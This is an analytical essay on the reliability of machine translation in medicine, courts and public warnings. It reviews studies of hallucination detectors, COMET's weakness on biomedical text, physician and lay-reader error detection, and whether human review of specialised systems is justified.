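The number of alarms can be very different from the number of errors. *Fact over Fiction*, the study of Sinhala–English translation, trained a detector to mark hallucinated words. Its AUROC was 0.97 on artificial errors that it hadn't seen before. When each translation was paired with the wrong Sinhala source, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, so the detector was using the source. However, a version trained without any Sinhala still reached 0.85. The artificial errors had evidently left traces in the English that a real mistranslation might not leave.

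The researchers then ran the detector on eight systems' translations of 1,485 sentences. The detector raised an alarm if it marked even one word, since a single wrong number can matter in a medical or legal text. It raised 51 alarms for the smaller of two NLLB-200 models and 433 for OPUS-MT, an open multilingual system.

Nobody checked how many of these alarms were real errors. In the earlier test, the detector flagged 4.5% of correct human translations. At that rate, 1,485 perfect translations would produce about 67 alarms, so all 51 of the NLLB-200 model's alarms could be false. OPUS-MT's 433 alarms are much harder to explain this way, although the detector may be flagging harmless differences between the model's translations and human ones. The researchers noticed false alarms for synonyms, such as "stated" for "said", and for English pronouns that Sinhala leaves out.

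The ranking of the systems is therefore more informative than the counts, but even the ranking is reliable only if false alarms are spread fairly evenly among the systems. The detector's training labels did not mark omissions, so it might not flag a translation that leaves out a warning. The training and test sentences came from the same web corpus, so it is unclear how well the detector would perform on text from another domain.

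### Trained metrics on biomedical text

Quality estimation models learn from human ratings, which are expensive and cover few kinds of text. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami argues that this makes the models more vulnerable to domain mismatch than translation systems, which can learn from much larger corpora. The ratings come mainly from annual translation contests, which often reuse the same domains, such as news. A metric can therefore look reliable in a contest partly because it learned from earlier rounds. In 2022 the organisers of the contest's metrics task called trained metrics robust to different domains.

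Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, tested that claim on biomedical text. Linguists with medical experience made about 25,000 judgements of research abstracts translated by 21 contest participants across 11 language pairs, marking the type and severity of each error. Professional translators produced new reference translations, because non-native speakers or machines might have written the original ones.

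The biomedical translations were more often free of errors than the ordinary contest data (72% of segments against 45%), but their errors were more serious. The linguists rated 8% of the biomedical errors critical and 44% major. In the contest data, 26% of errors were major, and most of that data was rated without a critical category.

Zouhar and colleagues measured how much each metric improved on simple ones such as BLEU and chrF. Comparing a metric's raw correlation with human judgments across domains would be misleading, because the correlation also depends on which translations are in the test. Metrics trained on human ratings, including COMET, had a large advantage over the simple metrics on contest text but a much smaller one on biomedical text, where some did worse than the simple metrics. BERTScore and Prism, which use pretrained models but no human ratings, showed no such drop.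 This supports the view that training on human ratings causes the problem, but Zouhar and colleagues had to assume that the simple metrics suit both domains equally well.

COMET was still the best metric on biomedical text in absolute terms, so a hospital would be wrong to switch back to BLEU.

As a possible remedy, the researchers retrained COMET on some of the biomedical judgements and tested it on the rest. The last column shows Kendall's tau as the share of pairs ranked in the right order, ignoring ties.

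| Biomedical judgements in training | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.287 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.313 | 66% |
| 6,000 | 0.328 | 66% |

The entire improvement is about two percentage points in terms of pairs, though Zouhar and colleagues call it dramatic. The first thousand judgements brought more than half of it. Collecting a thousand judgements is worthwhile for anyone who has to choose between systems, but the resulting metric can't be trusted to approve an individual discharge instruction.

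Further tests suggested that COMET had never learned to judge biomedical text well, rather than having learned how and then forgotten. More training on contest ratings didn't cause a sharp drop in its biomedical results. Training the underlying language model further on biomedical text improved BERTScore but not COMET. The retraining experiments covered only three language pairs, and biomedicine was the only new domain in the study, so the size of the problem elsewhere is uncertain.

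### Language models as judges

Since then, many researchers have asked large language models to judge translations, which seems to help where trained metrics are weakest. *M-Prometheus* (2025) reports that existing metrics underperform on literary translation, partly because a book excerpt needs so much context. A judge based on GPT-4 did very well, but one based on an open model was close to random. *Remedy-R* (2025) reports that a judge that reasons in words before giving a score matched or beat earlier metrics on three years of contest data. Those results are encouraging, but the older metrics also looked best on contest data.

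The 2025 contest results were less favourable for checking individual sentences. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that large LLMs ranked whole systems well, but that metrics using a human reference did better on single segments. A hospital wouldn't have such a reference. All kinds of software still had difficulty finding the erroneous words, and either missed errors or raised too many false alarms.

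Informal text also remains a problem. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) compared an LLM judge with XCOMET, a later relative of COMET, on translations tailored to particular audiences. The two disagreed on 21% to 50% of conversations, social media posts and comments, but on only about 10% of more formal texts. The researchers think XCOMET marked down good informal translations, partly because the human references were rather formal. That is plausible, but the disagreement alone can't show which of the two was right.

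*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found low agreement in both groups when humans and LLMs marked translation errors in detail. Some of the disagreement between a metric and a human rating is therefore noise in the rating. This noise limits how well any detector can score in such tests and how much a hospital should rely on one reviewer's opinion.

### Physicians who can't read the translation

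Doctors usually can't read the translated instructions they give patients. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of help with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The researchers took 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, many chosen because they were likely to cause errors, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians judged 13 of the translations inadequate and rated nine as carrying a moderate, high or life-threatening clinical risk.

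Each participant decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with it. Thirty saw a quality estimate, which was COMET-QE's score expressed as one of three descriptions, from "consistent with the source" to preserving only some of the meaning. The other 35 saw Google Translate's back-translation of the Chinese into English.

The main measure rewards physicians for being right and for knowing when they might be wrong. With S sentences and a confidence c from 1 to 5 for each decision, it is

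$$\text{CWA}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\pm\frac{c_s}{5}$$

Right decisions score positive and wrong ones negative, so a confident mistake lowers the score five times as much as a hesitant one. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 (apparently out of 100) with quality estimates, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation.

The results for dangerous sentences were quite different. The table gives the share of physicians who made the right decision on seven of the sentences.

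| Subject of the instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | With back-translation | With quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy and three drugs for it | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| The cause of a fainting fit | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
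| Not drinking or driving while on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoiding ibuprofen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The quality estimates explain much of this. COMET-QE gave its lowest rating to only two of the nine risky translations. It rated two others as consistent with the source and the remaining five, including both high-risk ones, as keeping most of the meaning. Those five ratings may have been accurate, but a sentence can keep most of its meaning and still get a dose wrong, so they did not give the physicians the information they needed.

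Back-translation has a poor reputation among researchers because the second translation can add errors or hide those of the first. In this experiment it was clearly the better protection against serious harm. But some of its advantage may have come from making physicians more suspicious of translations in general. The physicians with back-translations were worse at accepting adequate translations, and anyone who rejected every translation would have caught every dangerous one. The last row of the table also shows that back-translation isn't always enough.

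Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two, which seems sensible, but they didn't test it. The physicians had little confidence in either tool for clinical work, rating the quality estimates 2.6 out of 5 and Google Translate 1.6. The experiment covered only one language pair and one translation system, so the percentages may not apply to others.

### Lay people

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to decide whether Spanish translations of Covid-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were good enough and half weren't, so guessing would average 50% accuracy. After deciding alone, each person saw one of four aids and decided again.

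| Aid | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of questions and answers | 77% | 8% | 15% |
| Back-translation | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| Explanation by an LLM | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| Highlighted errors | 65% | 10% | 26% |

To make the question table, an LLM wrote questions about the English text and answered them twice, from the original and from a back-translation of the Spanish. Differing answers appeared in another colour. The colour draws attention to particular facts, such as who should isolate and for how long, and leaves the decision to the user.

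The LLM's explanations were the most likely to make people change a right decision to a wrong one, yet participants rated them just as helpful as the question table. Highlighting was the only aid that didn't significantly improve accuracy. It marked words in the Spanish text, which the participants couldn't read. Even with the best aid, nearly a quarter of decisions were wrong, and people were generally worse at recognising bad translations than good ones. The researchers inserted the errors artificially and chose examples on which bilingual judges mostly agreed, so real cases could be harder.

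These aids were for the sender of a translation. The patient or neighbour who receives it can read the translation but not the source. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied such readers among 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Visitors read four Spanish messages with English translations and used them to trace a fictional Spanish speaker's route through the museum, choosing between two photographs for each message. The second and third translations contained errors.

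Some errors produced odd English, such as "a bristle instrument" for a string instrument. Others read well but were misleading. One Spanish message described stepping on letters and signs, which fitted a photograph of a decorated floor. The translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested a wall of handwritten notes instead.

The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error. The 353 with some Spanish noticed the awkward English but not the fluent errors. The 63 with no Spanish didn't reliably notice either kind, although English speakers had spotted the awkward phrases when the researchers tested the material beforehand. This last group was small, so the study could have missed a modest ability to detect errors. But misleading translations clearly led both less proficient groups to choose the wrong photograph more often, and they were no less confident than with correct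 translations.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that people who didn't know Spanish relied on bad translations mainly because they couldn't check them, not because they were sure the translations were right. After losing a point because of a misleading error, participants more often tried to compare the English with the Spanish, but this didn't help those who knew little Spanish. The stakes were low, and volunteers at a language museum may read more carefully than most people, so a worried patient might do worse.

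The errors in all three experiments came from broad systems or from the researchers, so the results don't show how often readers would notice a narrow system's errors.

It is less clear what would help readers who don't know the source language. They can't read a back-translation, because it is in that language. Highlighting might work better for them than it did for senders, since it would mark words they understand. Ki and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

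## What happens in hospitals, courts and public warnings

Most documented harm from machine translation involves general-purpose systems such as Google Translate, because a nurse or a police officer already has one on a phone. These cases show the harm translation errors cause, but they are only indirect evidence of how specialised systems fail. Specialised systems in public service have a much shorter record, with better information about how organisations use them than about how often they are wrong.

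In medical research on machine translation, "harm" nearly always means potential harm. Bilingual raters read a translation and judge what could happen to a patient who followed it. The researchers don't follow up with patients, so their percentages don't measure how many people the errors actually hurt.

### Discharge instructions

Discharge instructions tell patients which medicines to take at home and when to come back. Many patients get them only in a language they can't read. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received instructions in that language. According to Imperial College London, staff at a London hospital trust often give this information in English or through informal, unverified translation.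 A machine translation with some errors may therefore be better than what a patient gets now.

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations…*, Khoong and colleagues (2019) tested Google Translate on 100 real sets of instructions from an emergency department, containing 647 sentences. It translated 92% of the sentences correctly into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Raters judged that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm.

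These rates are per sentence, but a patient takes home a whole document. If each sentence has a probability p of a harmful error, and errors occur independently, the chance that a document of n sentences contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At the average of 6.5 sentences per document, this gives about 12% for Spanish and 42% for Chinese. The true figures are probably lower because errors tend to cluster in difficult documents.

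Later studies tested more languages. Taira, Kreger and colleagues asked volunteer native speakers to judge translations of 20 common phrases (*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, 2021). Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested Google Translate and ChatGPT-4 on instructions written for particular patients (*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, 2025). The table shows the share of phrases or sentences judged accurate in each study.

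| Language | Khoong and colleagues, Google Translate | Taira and colleagues, Google Translate | Kong and colleagues, Google Translate | Kong and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 92% | 94% | At least 90% | At least 90% |
| Chinese | 81% | 82% | At least 90% | At least 90% |
| Russian | – | – | About 80% | About 89% |
| Tagalog | – | 90% | – | – |
| Korean | – | 83% | – | – |
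| Farsi | – | 68% | – | – |
| Armenian | – | 55% | – | – |

The improvement in Chinese is probably real, though the texts differ. Khoong worked on both the 2019 and the 2025 studies, so they probably used similar standards. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, reports that up to 6% of the Russian instruction sets in the 2025 study contained a potentially harmful error. That rate is per document, so it can't be compared directly with the 2019 rate for Chinese, which was 8% of sentences.

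A comparison with professional translators is more useful to a hospital than an accuracy score. In 2024, Brewster and colleagues compared ChatGPT and Google Translate with professionals on standardised discharge instructions for children. The two systems performed about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole, according to the summary in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026).

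Standardised instructions are cleaner than what doctors write. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, therefore took 34 documents that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued to families. They divided these into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words and had each translated by a professional and by Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural system. Other professional translators rated both versions without knowing which was which. An error counted as clinically important if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

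The next table covers the three languages for which the hospital used Microsoft's general models. Each cell gives the machine's share first, then the professionals'.

| Language | Sections with a clinically important error | Documents with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% / 7% | 24% / 12% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% / 20% | 88% / 59% |
| Somali | 92% / 13% | 97% / 32% |

In Spanish, the machine and the professionals each made such errors in ten sections. The machine's errors were in eight documents and the professionals' in four, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In Somali, hardly any documents were safe to hand over.

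The professional translators' error rates were surprisingly high. More than half of their Chinese documents contained a clinically important error, although the threshold was low enough that a delay in care counted. A different rater might have been more lenient, but the same person always scored both versions of a section, so the gap between machine and professional is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

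The paper illustrates its rating scale with several errors, without specifying whether the machine or a person made them. In one, a warning to expect "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry", which a parent would probably recognise as a mistake. In another, an instruction to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, became an instruction about a test tube. The raters gave the test tube error the worst possible score.

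The hospital had also considered a large language model (LLM), but its informatics leaders preferred a conventional neural system, partly because they feared that an LLM would hallucinate. That reasoning is doubtful, since conventional neural systems also hallucinate and the preliminary quality comparison used only two documents per language.

Wu, Mackey and colleagues compared the public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate from September 2024. An emergency physician wrote four short instructions, adapted from real ones, about abdominal pain, chest pain, a broken wrist and bleeding in pregnancy. The researchers used each tool to translate them into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One professional medical translator per language rated the results.

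Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful text in two of the four Albanian instructions and one of the four Portuguese ones. ChatGPT-4 produced none in any of its 12 translations. This is encouraging but weak evidence of safety, because if the translations were independent, a tool that produced potentially harmful text 22% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing none in 12.

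The harmful passages involved abbreviations and explanations of diagnoses or test results. Edited leaflets contain few abbreviations, so tests on them could miss such errors.

### High scores without a harm rate

The most recent general models look much better, at least by automatic scores. Anyaegbuna and colleagues had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 translate 22 documents into eight languages, including Tagalog and Haitian Creole. They then translated the results back into English and measured their similarity to the originals with LaBSE, a multilingual encoder like LASER. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Spanish 0.954, out of a maximum of 1.

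A model that translates in both directions might undo its own mistakes on the way back, so the researchers repeated the test with a different model doing the back-translation. The average score fell by only 0.001. They also checked whether high scores came from leaving English medical terms in place. Tagalog translations kept 68% of such terms, but across the two low-resource languages, keeping them did not correlate with higher scores.

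The score may not measure safety. Professional translations put through the same procedure scored between 0.92 and 0.94, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.987. The model probably scored higher because literal translations return to the original English more easily than idiomatic ones, rather than because it preserved meaning better than the professionals did. A sentence with "ten tablets" instead of "one tablet" would probably also stay close to the original by this measure.

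Whether the languages come out equal also depends on the metric. High-resource languages scored higher on COMET, which compared the translations with professional ones, and the difference (0.879 to 0.837) was statistically significant. The documents were cancer education materials and official vaccine leaflets, which are carefully edited and may have been in the models' training data along with their published translations. The study is good evidence that newer models no longer fail badly in Haitian Creole on edited text. But it didn't have people count harmful errors, so it can't show that the problem Brewster and colleagues found has gone.

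Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite a survey in which 57% of US physicians said they already used AI translation or planned to within a year.

### Emergency departments in Northern Ireland

Emerson (2026), in *Lost in translation*, an Irish Times column of 3 December, presents AI translation in health care as a good news story, arguing that if the technology can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. Emerson appears to be referring to a scheme in Northern Ireland's Southern Trust, which runs the emergency departments at Craigavon Area and Daisy Hill hospitals.

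Southern Trust's *Pocket translation device improving patient care* (2024) describes a handheld device that translates speech or text in up to 108 languages. Staff use it when a patient arrives without an interpreter, or when they can't find one in time for an urgent appointment, so that the first consultation can go ahead. A manager says the device should "enhance, not replace" existing services. The pilot was to run from September 2024 to March 2025, according to Digital Health's *Translation tech for patients trialled in Northern Ireland* (2024).

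The evaluation is CYPSP's *Trial a Translator* (2025), a set of slides from a partnership of children's services. After trying three devices, the project bought 65 more for emergency departments, family doctors and community services. In a survey, all respondents found the device easy to use, 95% thought it improved contact with patients, and 67% had no difficulties with it. The slides don't give the number of respondents. They quote grateful patients, including a Bulgarian woman who was relieved that nobody else had to be involved in the conversation.

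None of this measures whether the translations were right, and a patient may leave pleased with a conversation in which the device mistranslated an allergy. The slides advise staff to check the text on the screen to make sure the device has recognised what was said. That can catch an error in the English, but a nurse who doesn't know Arabic can't check the Arabic translation.

The scheme is still easy to defend for the purpose its managers describe. BSO, which arranges interpreters for the region's health service, received 133,059 requests in the year to March 2026 and failed to provide an interpreter for 5,991 of them, or 4.5% (BSO, 2026). In the Southern Trust area, 1,382 patients or appointments went without an interpreter. In these cases, the alternative to the device was gestures, a relative or a cancelled appointment. Unlike printed discharge instructions, a conversation also gives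 both sides a chance to notice a misunderstanding when the next answer makes no sense.

The column's inference is therefore weak. An emergency department is demanding, but the staff there use the device for the tasks where errors are easiest to repair. Its success there is little evidence of how well it would work for consent forms or court hearings.

St James's Hospital in Dublin is also looking for a technological solution, after a year in which it hired interpreters 9,382 times (*St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, Waterford News & Star, 2026). If a hospital buys translation software to hire interpreters less often, the software should be compared with a professional interpreter. That is a much higher standard than the one for a device used only when no interpreter is available.

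### Police, asylum and public information

Courts have a similar financial motive. The Irish Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting and is considering AI translators (Murphy, 2026, *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*). No study of court or police translation gives error rates like those for discharge instructions. The evidence consists of individual cases that came to light because somebody eventually found the error. These cases show how a wrong translation does damage, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

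In October 2017, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. The post showed him beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew. The bulldozer made this mistranslation plausible, since attackers had used such vehicles before. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and the police released him after questioning him for some hours.

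A much smaller error decided a Kansas case, *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018). A state trooper had used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car, and found several kilograms of drugs. The trooper's question came out as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which literally asks whether he can look for the car, because "buscar" means to search for something rather than to search inside it. The federal court ruled that the driver hadn't validly consented and excluded the evidence.

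Asylum cases are especially vulnerable to small errors because officials compare an applicant's statements and treat discrepancies as signs of lying. In 2023 the technology news site Rest of World described a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan whose claim a US court had rejected. She had said in interviews that she went through an event alone, but her written application seemed to mention other people. Uma Mirkhail, a translator who reviewed the papers, found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we". The public evidence for this case is mainly Mirkhail's account, but it is believable that a mistranslated pronoun could lead to a rejection.

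The latest British case involves no known translation error. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, quotes the relevant part of a judgment of 5 October 2026 from the First-tier Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals. AA was appealing against the refusal of a protection claim. A witness, YR, had written a letter saying that he knew AA from political activity in Egypt and that AA belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood.

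YR first told the judge that his daughter had translated the letter into English. The judge then noticed a sentence near the end that was plainly a chatbot's offer to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format" or more neutral wording. When asked about it, YR said he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and had his daughter compare the two versions.

The judge thought it unfortunate that the tribunal had to discover this itself, when AA's solicitors had filed the letter. But the Home Office's representative didn't argue that the translation made the evidence less reliable, because a person had helped check it. So the case doesn't establish whether tribunals accept machine translations, but it does show how easily an undeclared one can go unnoticed. The judge found out only because ChatGPT had added a sentence and nobody had deleted it. Without that sentence, a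 translation with "we" in place of "I" would have gone unnoticed unless the daughter caught the error.

An error in public information can mislead many more people at once. In January 2021, the website of Virginia's health department relied on Google Translate for its Spanish version. The English text said that the Covid-19 vaccine was not required, but the Spanish said that it was not necessary. The Spanish sentence is fluent, but it reads as medical advice against vaccination.

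### A hospital's attempt to specialise

All the clinical results so far come from general systems, but the Seattle study also includes a rare test of specialisation in a real hospital. Martos and colleagues trained Microsoft's system further on documents for patients that the hospital's own translators had produced: 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Microsoft didn't offer this training for Somali, where it was needed most.

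Bilingual staff then compared the specialised and general versions on two discharge instructions per language, without knowing which was which. They preferred the specialised version only in Vietnamese, and the hospital went back to the general model for Spanish and Chinese.

Two documents are far too few to settle the question, but the result is a useful warning because Spanish had by far the most training documents and apparently gained nothing. The specialised versions differed mainly in formatting and register, and used more complex language. One possible explanation is genre, since the training documents were approved educational texts, whereas the discharge instructions came from individual doctors, though most used templates.

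Only the specialised Vietnamese model reached the main test. It made clinically important errors in 41% of sections, compared with 14% for professionals, and 28 of its 34 documents contained at least one such error. The researchers didn't run the general Vietnamese model on all 34, so the size of any improvement is unknown. Even with the additional training, the system wasn't good enough to use without a human check.

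More hospitals are trying translation tools built for medicine. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes one that Monash Health, a Melbourne hospital network, is developing with Heidi, a health technology company. The tool translates conversations in real time and will initially cover ten languages. In the network, 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home. The results would be valuable if the evaluation counts errors as well as measuring user satisfaction.

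### Weather warnings, patents, EU documents and judgments

Four public bodies have used specialised translation on a larger scale. The table summarises how each system works.

| System | Training | What it translates | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Weather Service | Software from the company Lilt, adapted to weather terminology | Forecasts and warnings, in five languages by 2025 | Forecasters helped to train it; the public website began as an experiment |
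| European Commission, eTranslation | Largely the EU institutions' own translations, with separate engines for different kinds of text | Documents from EU staff, public authorities and other registered users | EU translators revise official texts; other users have to check for themselves |
| WIPO Translate | Patent texts, at least originally | Patents and other technical text | Normally only the reader |
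| India's Supreme Court, SUVAS | Judicial documents | Mainly judgments, from English into Indian languages | Human translators |

The Weather Service has the strongest case for automation, because a tornado warning is useless if it arrives an hour late. For decades its forecasters had translated by hand, which took time they needed for forecasting. Warnings are also unusually well suited to a narrow system. Unlike a hospital, which can't control how patients describe their pain, the service writes its own warnings in a limited vocabulary and a fixed style, so it can keep the input close to the training text.

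The National Weather Service's best-documented translation failure was administrative. In April 2025, the Associated Press reported that the service had stopped its translations because its contract with Lilt had lapsed. They resumed later that month. The AP also described a Spanish-speaking family in Kentucky who, during the tornadoes of 2021, ignored a warning in English because they couldn't understand it, then took shelter when the same warning arrived in Spanish. Besides the risk of mistranslation, a service that depends on one supplier risks losing all its translations at once.

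eTranslation deals with variety by letting users choose between engines, such as one for formal EU language and one for general text. This acknowledges that a system trained on legislation may be wrong for a press release. It also leaves the choice to a user, who may not know which kind of text a document is, or may simply keep the default. For official texts, a professional translator can correct the consequences. A small business that uses the same engine to read a contract has no such protection.

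People searching patent databases can tolerate translation errors more easily than other users. They want to know whether an invention already exists, and can order a professional translation of the few patents that matter. They are often engineers who know the field and would be suspicious of an absurd technical claim. Neither WIPO's system nor the Commission's is associated with a well-known case of harm like those from policing. That may be due as much to expert readers and modest uses as to the quality of the translations.

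The stakes are higher in India's system because it serves people who can't read the judgment in their own case. The Supreme Court introduced the system, called SUVAS, in 2019 and has since published tens of thousands of judgments in Hindi and other Indian languages. Indian judges have explained the need for human review with the phrase "leave granted", which means that the court allows an appeal to proceed but was translated into Hindi as an approved holiday.

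Courts use "leave" in this sense every day, so a specialised system should have translated it correctly. Training on legal documents evidently didn't ensure that in this instance. A translator who knows the law can correct the error in seconds. The court protects itself with a notice that the translation is only for the litigant's understanding and that the English text is authoritative. That notice is of little help to a litigant who reads only Hindi, unless they have a lawyer who can read both languages.

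## Whether lost quality justifies limits on deployment

Human review like that used by India's Supreme Court is slow and expensive, and an organisation whose system scores very well on legal or medical text may wonder whether the review is worth paying for. The argument for limiting the deployment of such systems has four premises.

1. A narrow system loses much of its quality outside its domain.
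2. Real use brings such text, even within one profession.
3. The people who depend on the translation often can't see that it has failed.
4. Some of the errors do serious harm.

If all four are true, good in-domain scores don't justify using the system unsupervised. This conclusion is much weaker than a ban, because it allows supervised use and uses where errors do little harm, such as searching patents. It also doesn't apply to an organisation that has tested the system on its own text, which is better evidence than an in-domain score.

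The evidence is strongest for the loss of quality. In the German–English test with a clean split, no narrow system kept more than 41% of the all-domain system's score on another domain. The evidence on readers and on harm is good but indirect, since it comes mostly from broad systems, and the medical studies rated potential rather than actual harm. The premise about real use has the least support. A hospital obviously produces some text unlike a drug leaflet, but researchers chose the test sets for the experiments, so the results don't show how much of a hospital's text differs in this way.

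### What an in-domain test hides

A small share of unfamiliar text is enough to make an in-domain test misleading. Let N be the number of sentences, q the share that is out-of-domain, and h the hallucination rate for each kind of text. The expected number of hallucinations is

$$H=N\big[(1-q)\,h_{\text{in}}+q\,h_{\text{out}}\big]$$

Suppose a hospital translates 10,000 sentences, 5% of them out-of-domain, and its system hallucinates at the rates Müller and colleagues measured for their medical system, 2% in-domain and 35% out-of-domain. The 9,500 in-domain sentences would produce 190 hallucinations and the 500 out-of-domain sentences 175, or 365 in total. Someone who had tested the system only on in-domain leaflets would expect 200. If about 6% of the sentences were out-of-domain, the true number would be double the expected one.

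The 35% out-of-domain rate may be too high for a hospital, because it is an average over text that included the Koran and film subtitles, and a doctor's note probably resembles a leaflet more than either of those does. The 2% in-domain rate may also be too high, because the rater marked 2% of the human translations as hallucinations too. If the true in-domain rate is near zero, as it could be, anyone relying on the in-domain test would expect almost no hallucinations rather than 175.

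Hallucinations are only some of the bad translations. The same rater judged 84% of the neural system's out-of-domain output inadequate, which would be 420 of the 500 unfamiliar sentences.

### Using a broad model instead

One objection is that if a broad model translates everything better, a hospital can use that model, and the weaknesses of narrow systems no longer matter. This objection has become much stronger since 2019. The highest hallucination rate Wu, Liu and colleagues reported for unselected LLM translations was about 0.24%. At that rate, the 10,000 sentences would contain about 24 hallucinations instead of 365.

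For a hospital that translates into Spanish, I would expect few good reasons to choose a narrow system on quality grounds.

But the objection only refutes the argument for narrow systems, and doesn't show that a broad model is safe without supervision. The system that made clinically important errors in 92% of the Somali sections in Seattle was a general one.

A broad model's average score can also hide weaker results on some kinds of text or in some languages. The four LLMs that Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested averaged 0.984 for similarity after back-translation on cancer education materials but 0.919 on vaccine leaflets, although both are edited texts for patients. When their output was compared with professional translations, the four models had almost identical COMET scores (0.871 to 0.876), but scores clearly differed between high- and low-resource languages. The researchers conclude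 that the choice of language pair matters more than the choice of model. A hospital that has picked a leading model therefore still needs to know how well the model performs in each language.

The original argument applies in full to organisations that can't use a broad model, either because their text has to stay on a small local machine or because the available models handle the language very poorly.

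### Restricting the input

An organisation can also try to make sure that its system never receives unfamiliar text. The US National Weather Service comes close to this with its warnings.

A hospital could go further and write, say, 300 standard sentences with gaps for the dose and the date. A professional would translate each sentence once, and software would fill the gaps and check that the numbers match. Staff could still pick the wrong sentence, but the software could not hallucinate a translation. This is an excellent solution for routine instructions, but it no longer uses neural translation. A narrow system is most useful for text that is too varied to translate in advance but still uniform in style, such as weather warnings.

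Templates don't help much if the system translates the language poorly. Most of the discharge instructions in the Seattle study used them, and the Somali translations were still nearly all unsafe. Templates also cover only one side of a conversation, because patients can't be limited to approved sentences when they describe their pain. A nurse who needs to say something that isn't in the templates will probably type it anyway, unless the software blocks it.

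The objection therefore succeeds where the organisation writes all the text and enforces the limits. Both conditions hold for weather warnings and some leaflets, but for very little of the communication on a hospital ward.

### Sending doubtful sentences to people

It may not matter that patients can't see a failure if software can detect it. A detector that catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of the other translations would catch 292 of the 365 hallucinations in the example and miss 73. It would also raise about 964 false alarms, so reviewers would have to read about 1,256 sentences. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of out-of-domain text.

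| Out-of-domain share | Hallucinations | Sentences sent to review | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 1,140 | 40 |
| 1% | 233 | 1,163 | 47 |
| 5% | 365 | 1,256 | 73 |
| 10% | 530 | 1,371 | 106 |
| 20% | 860 | 1,602 | 172 |

Reviewers would read about an eighth of the text, which at a minute per sentence would take about 21 hours, compared with 167 for reading everything. The number of hallucinations that reach patients would fall by four-fifths.

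However, more than three-quarters of the alarms would be false, and people who mostly see false alarms tend to become careless. If the reviewers overlooked a tenth of the flagged hallucinations, another 29 would get through, for a total of 102.

The assumed detector is also rather good. When Xu and colleagues tested COMET-QE on EU law, it caught 71% of the hallucinations but, judging by its false alarms, wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the other translations. Some other detectors they tested did better, but the best one needed access to the translation system's internals.

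Checking the input as well would help. If software could recognise all 500 unfamiliar sentences and send them to people, and the detector checked only the rest, reviewers would read 1,583 sentences and 38 hallucinations would remain. Real input checks are less accurate, but the example suggests the two kinds of check work better together.

Detectors are weakest against errors such as a wrong dose, which change one detail of an otherwise good translation. They can greatly reduce how much ordinary text people need to review, but they can't replace human review of prescriptions.

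### When the alternative is no translation

Limits on machine translation can do harm too. Anyaegbuna and colleagues report that 27.3 million US residents prefer a language other than English. They note that hospitals often use professional translation selectively, leaving gaps for less common languages and for quickly written documents such as discharge instructions. If a hospital forbids unreviewed machine translation and doesn't hire more translators, many patients will get documents in English or rely on a relative to translate.

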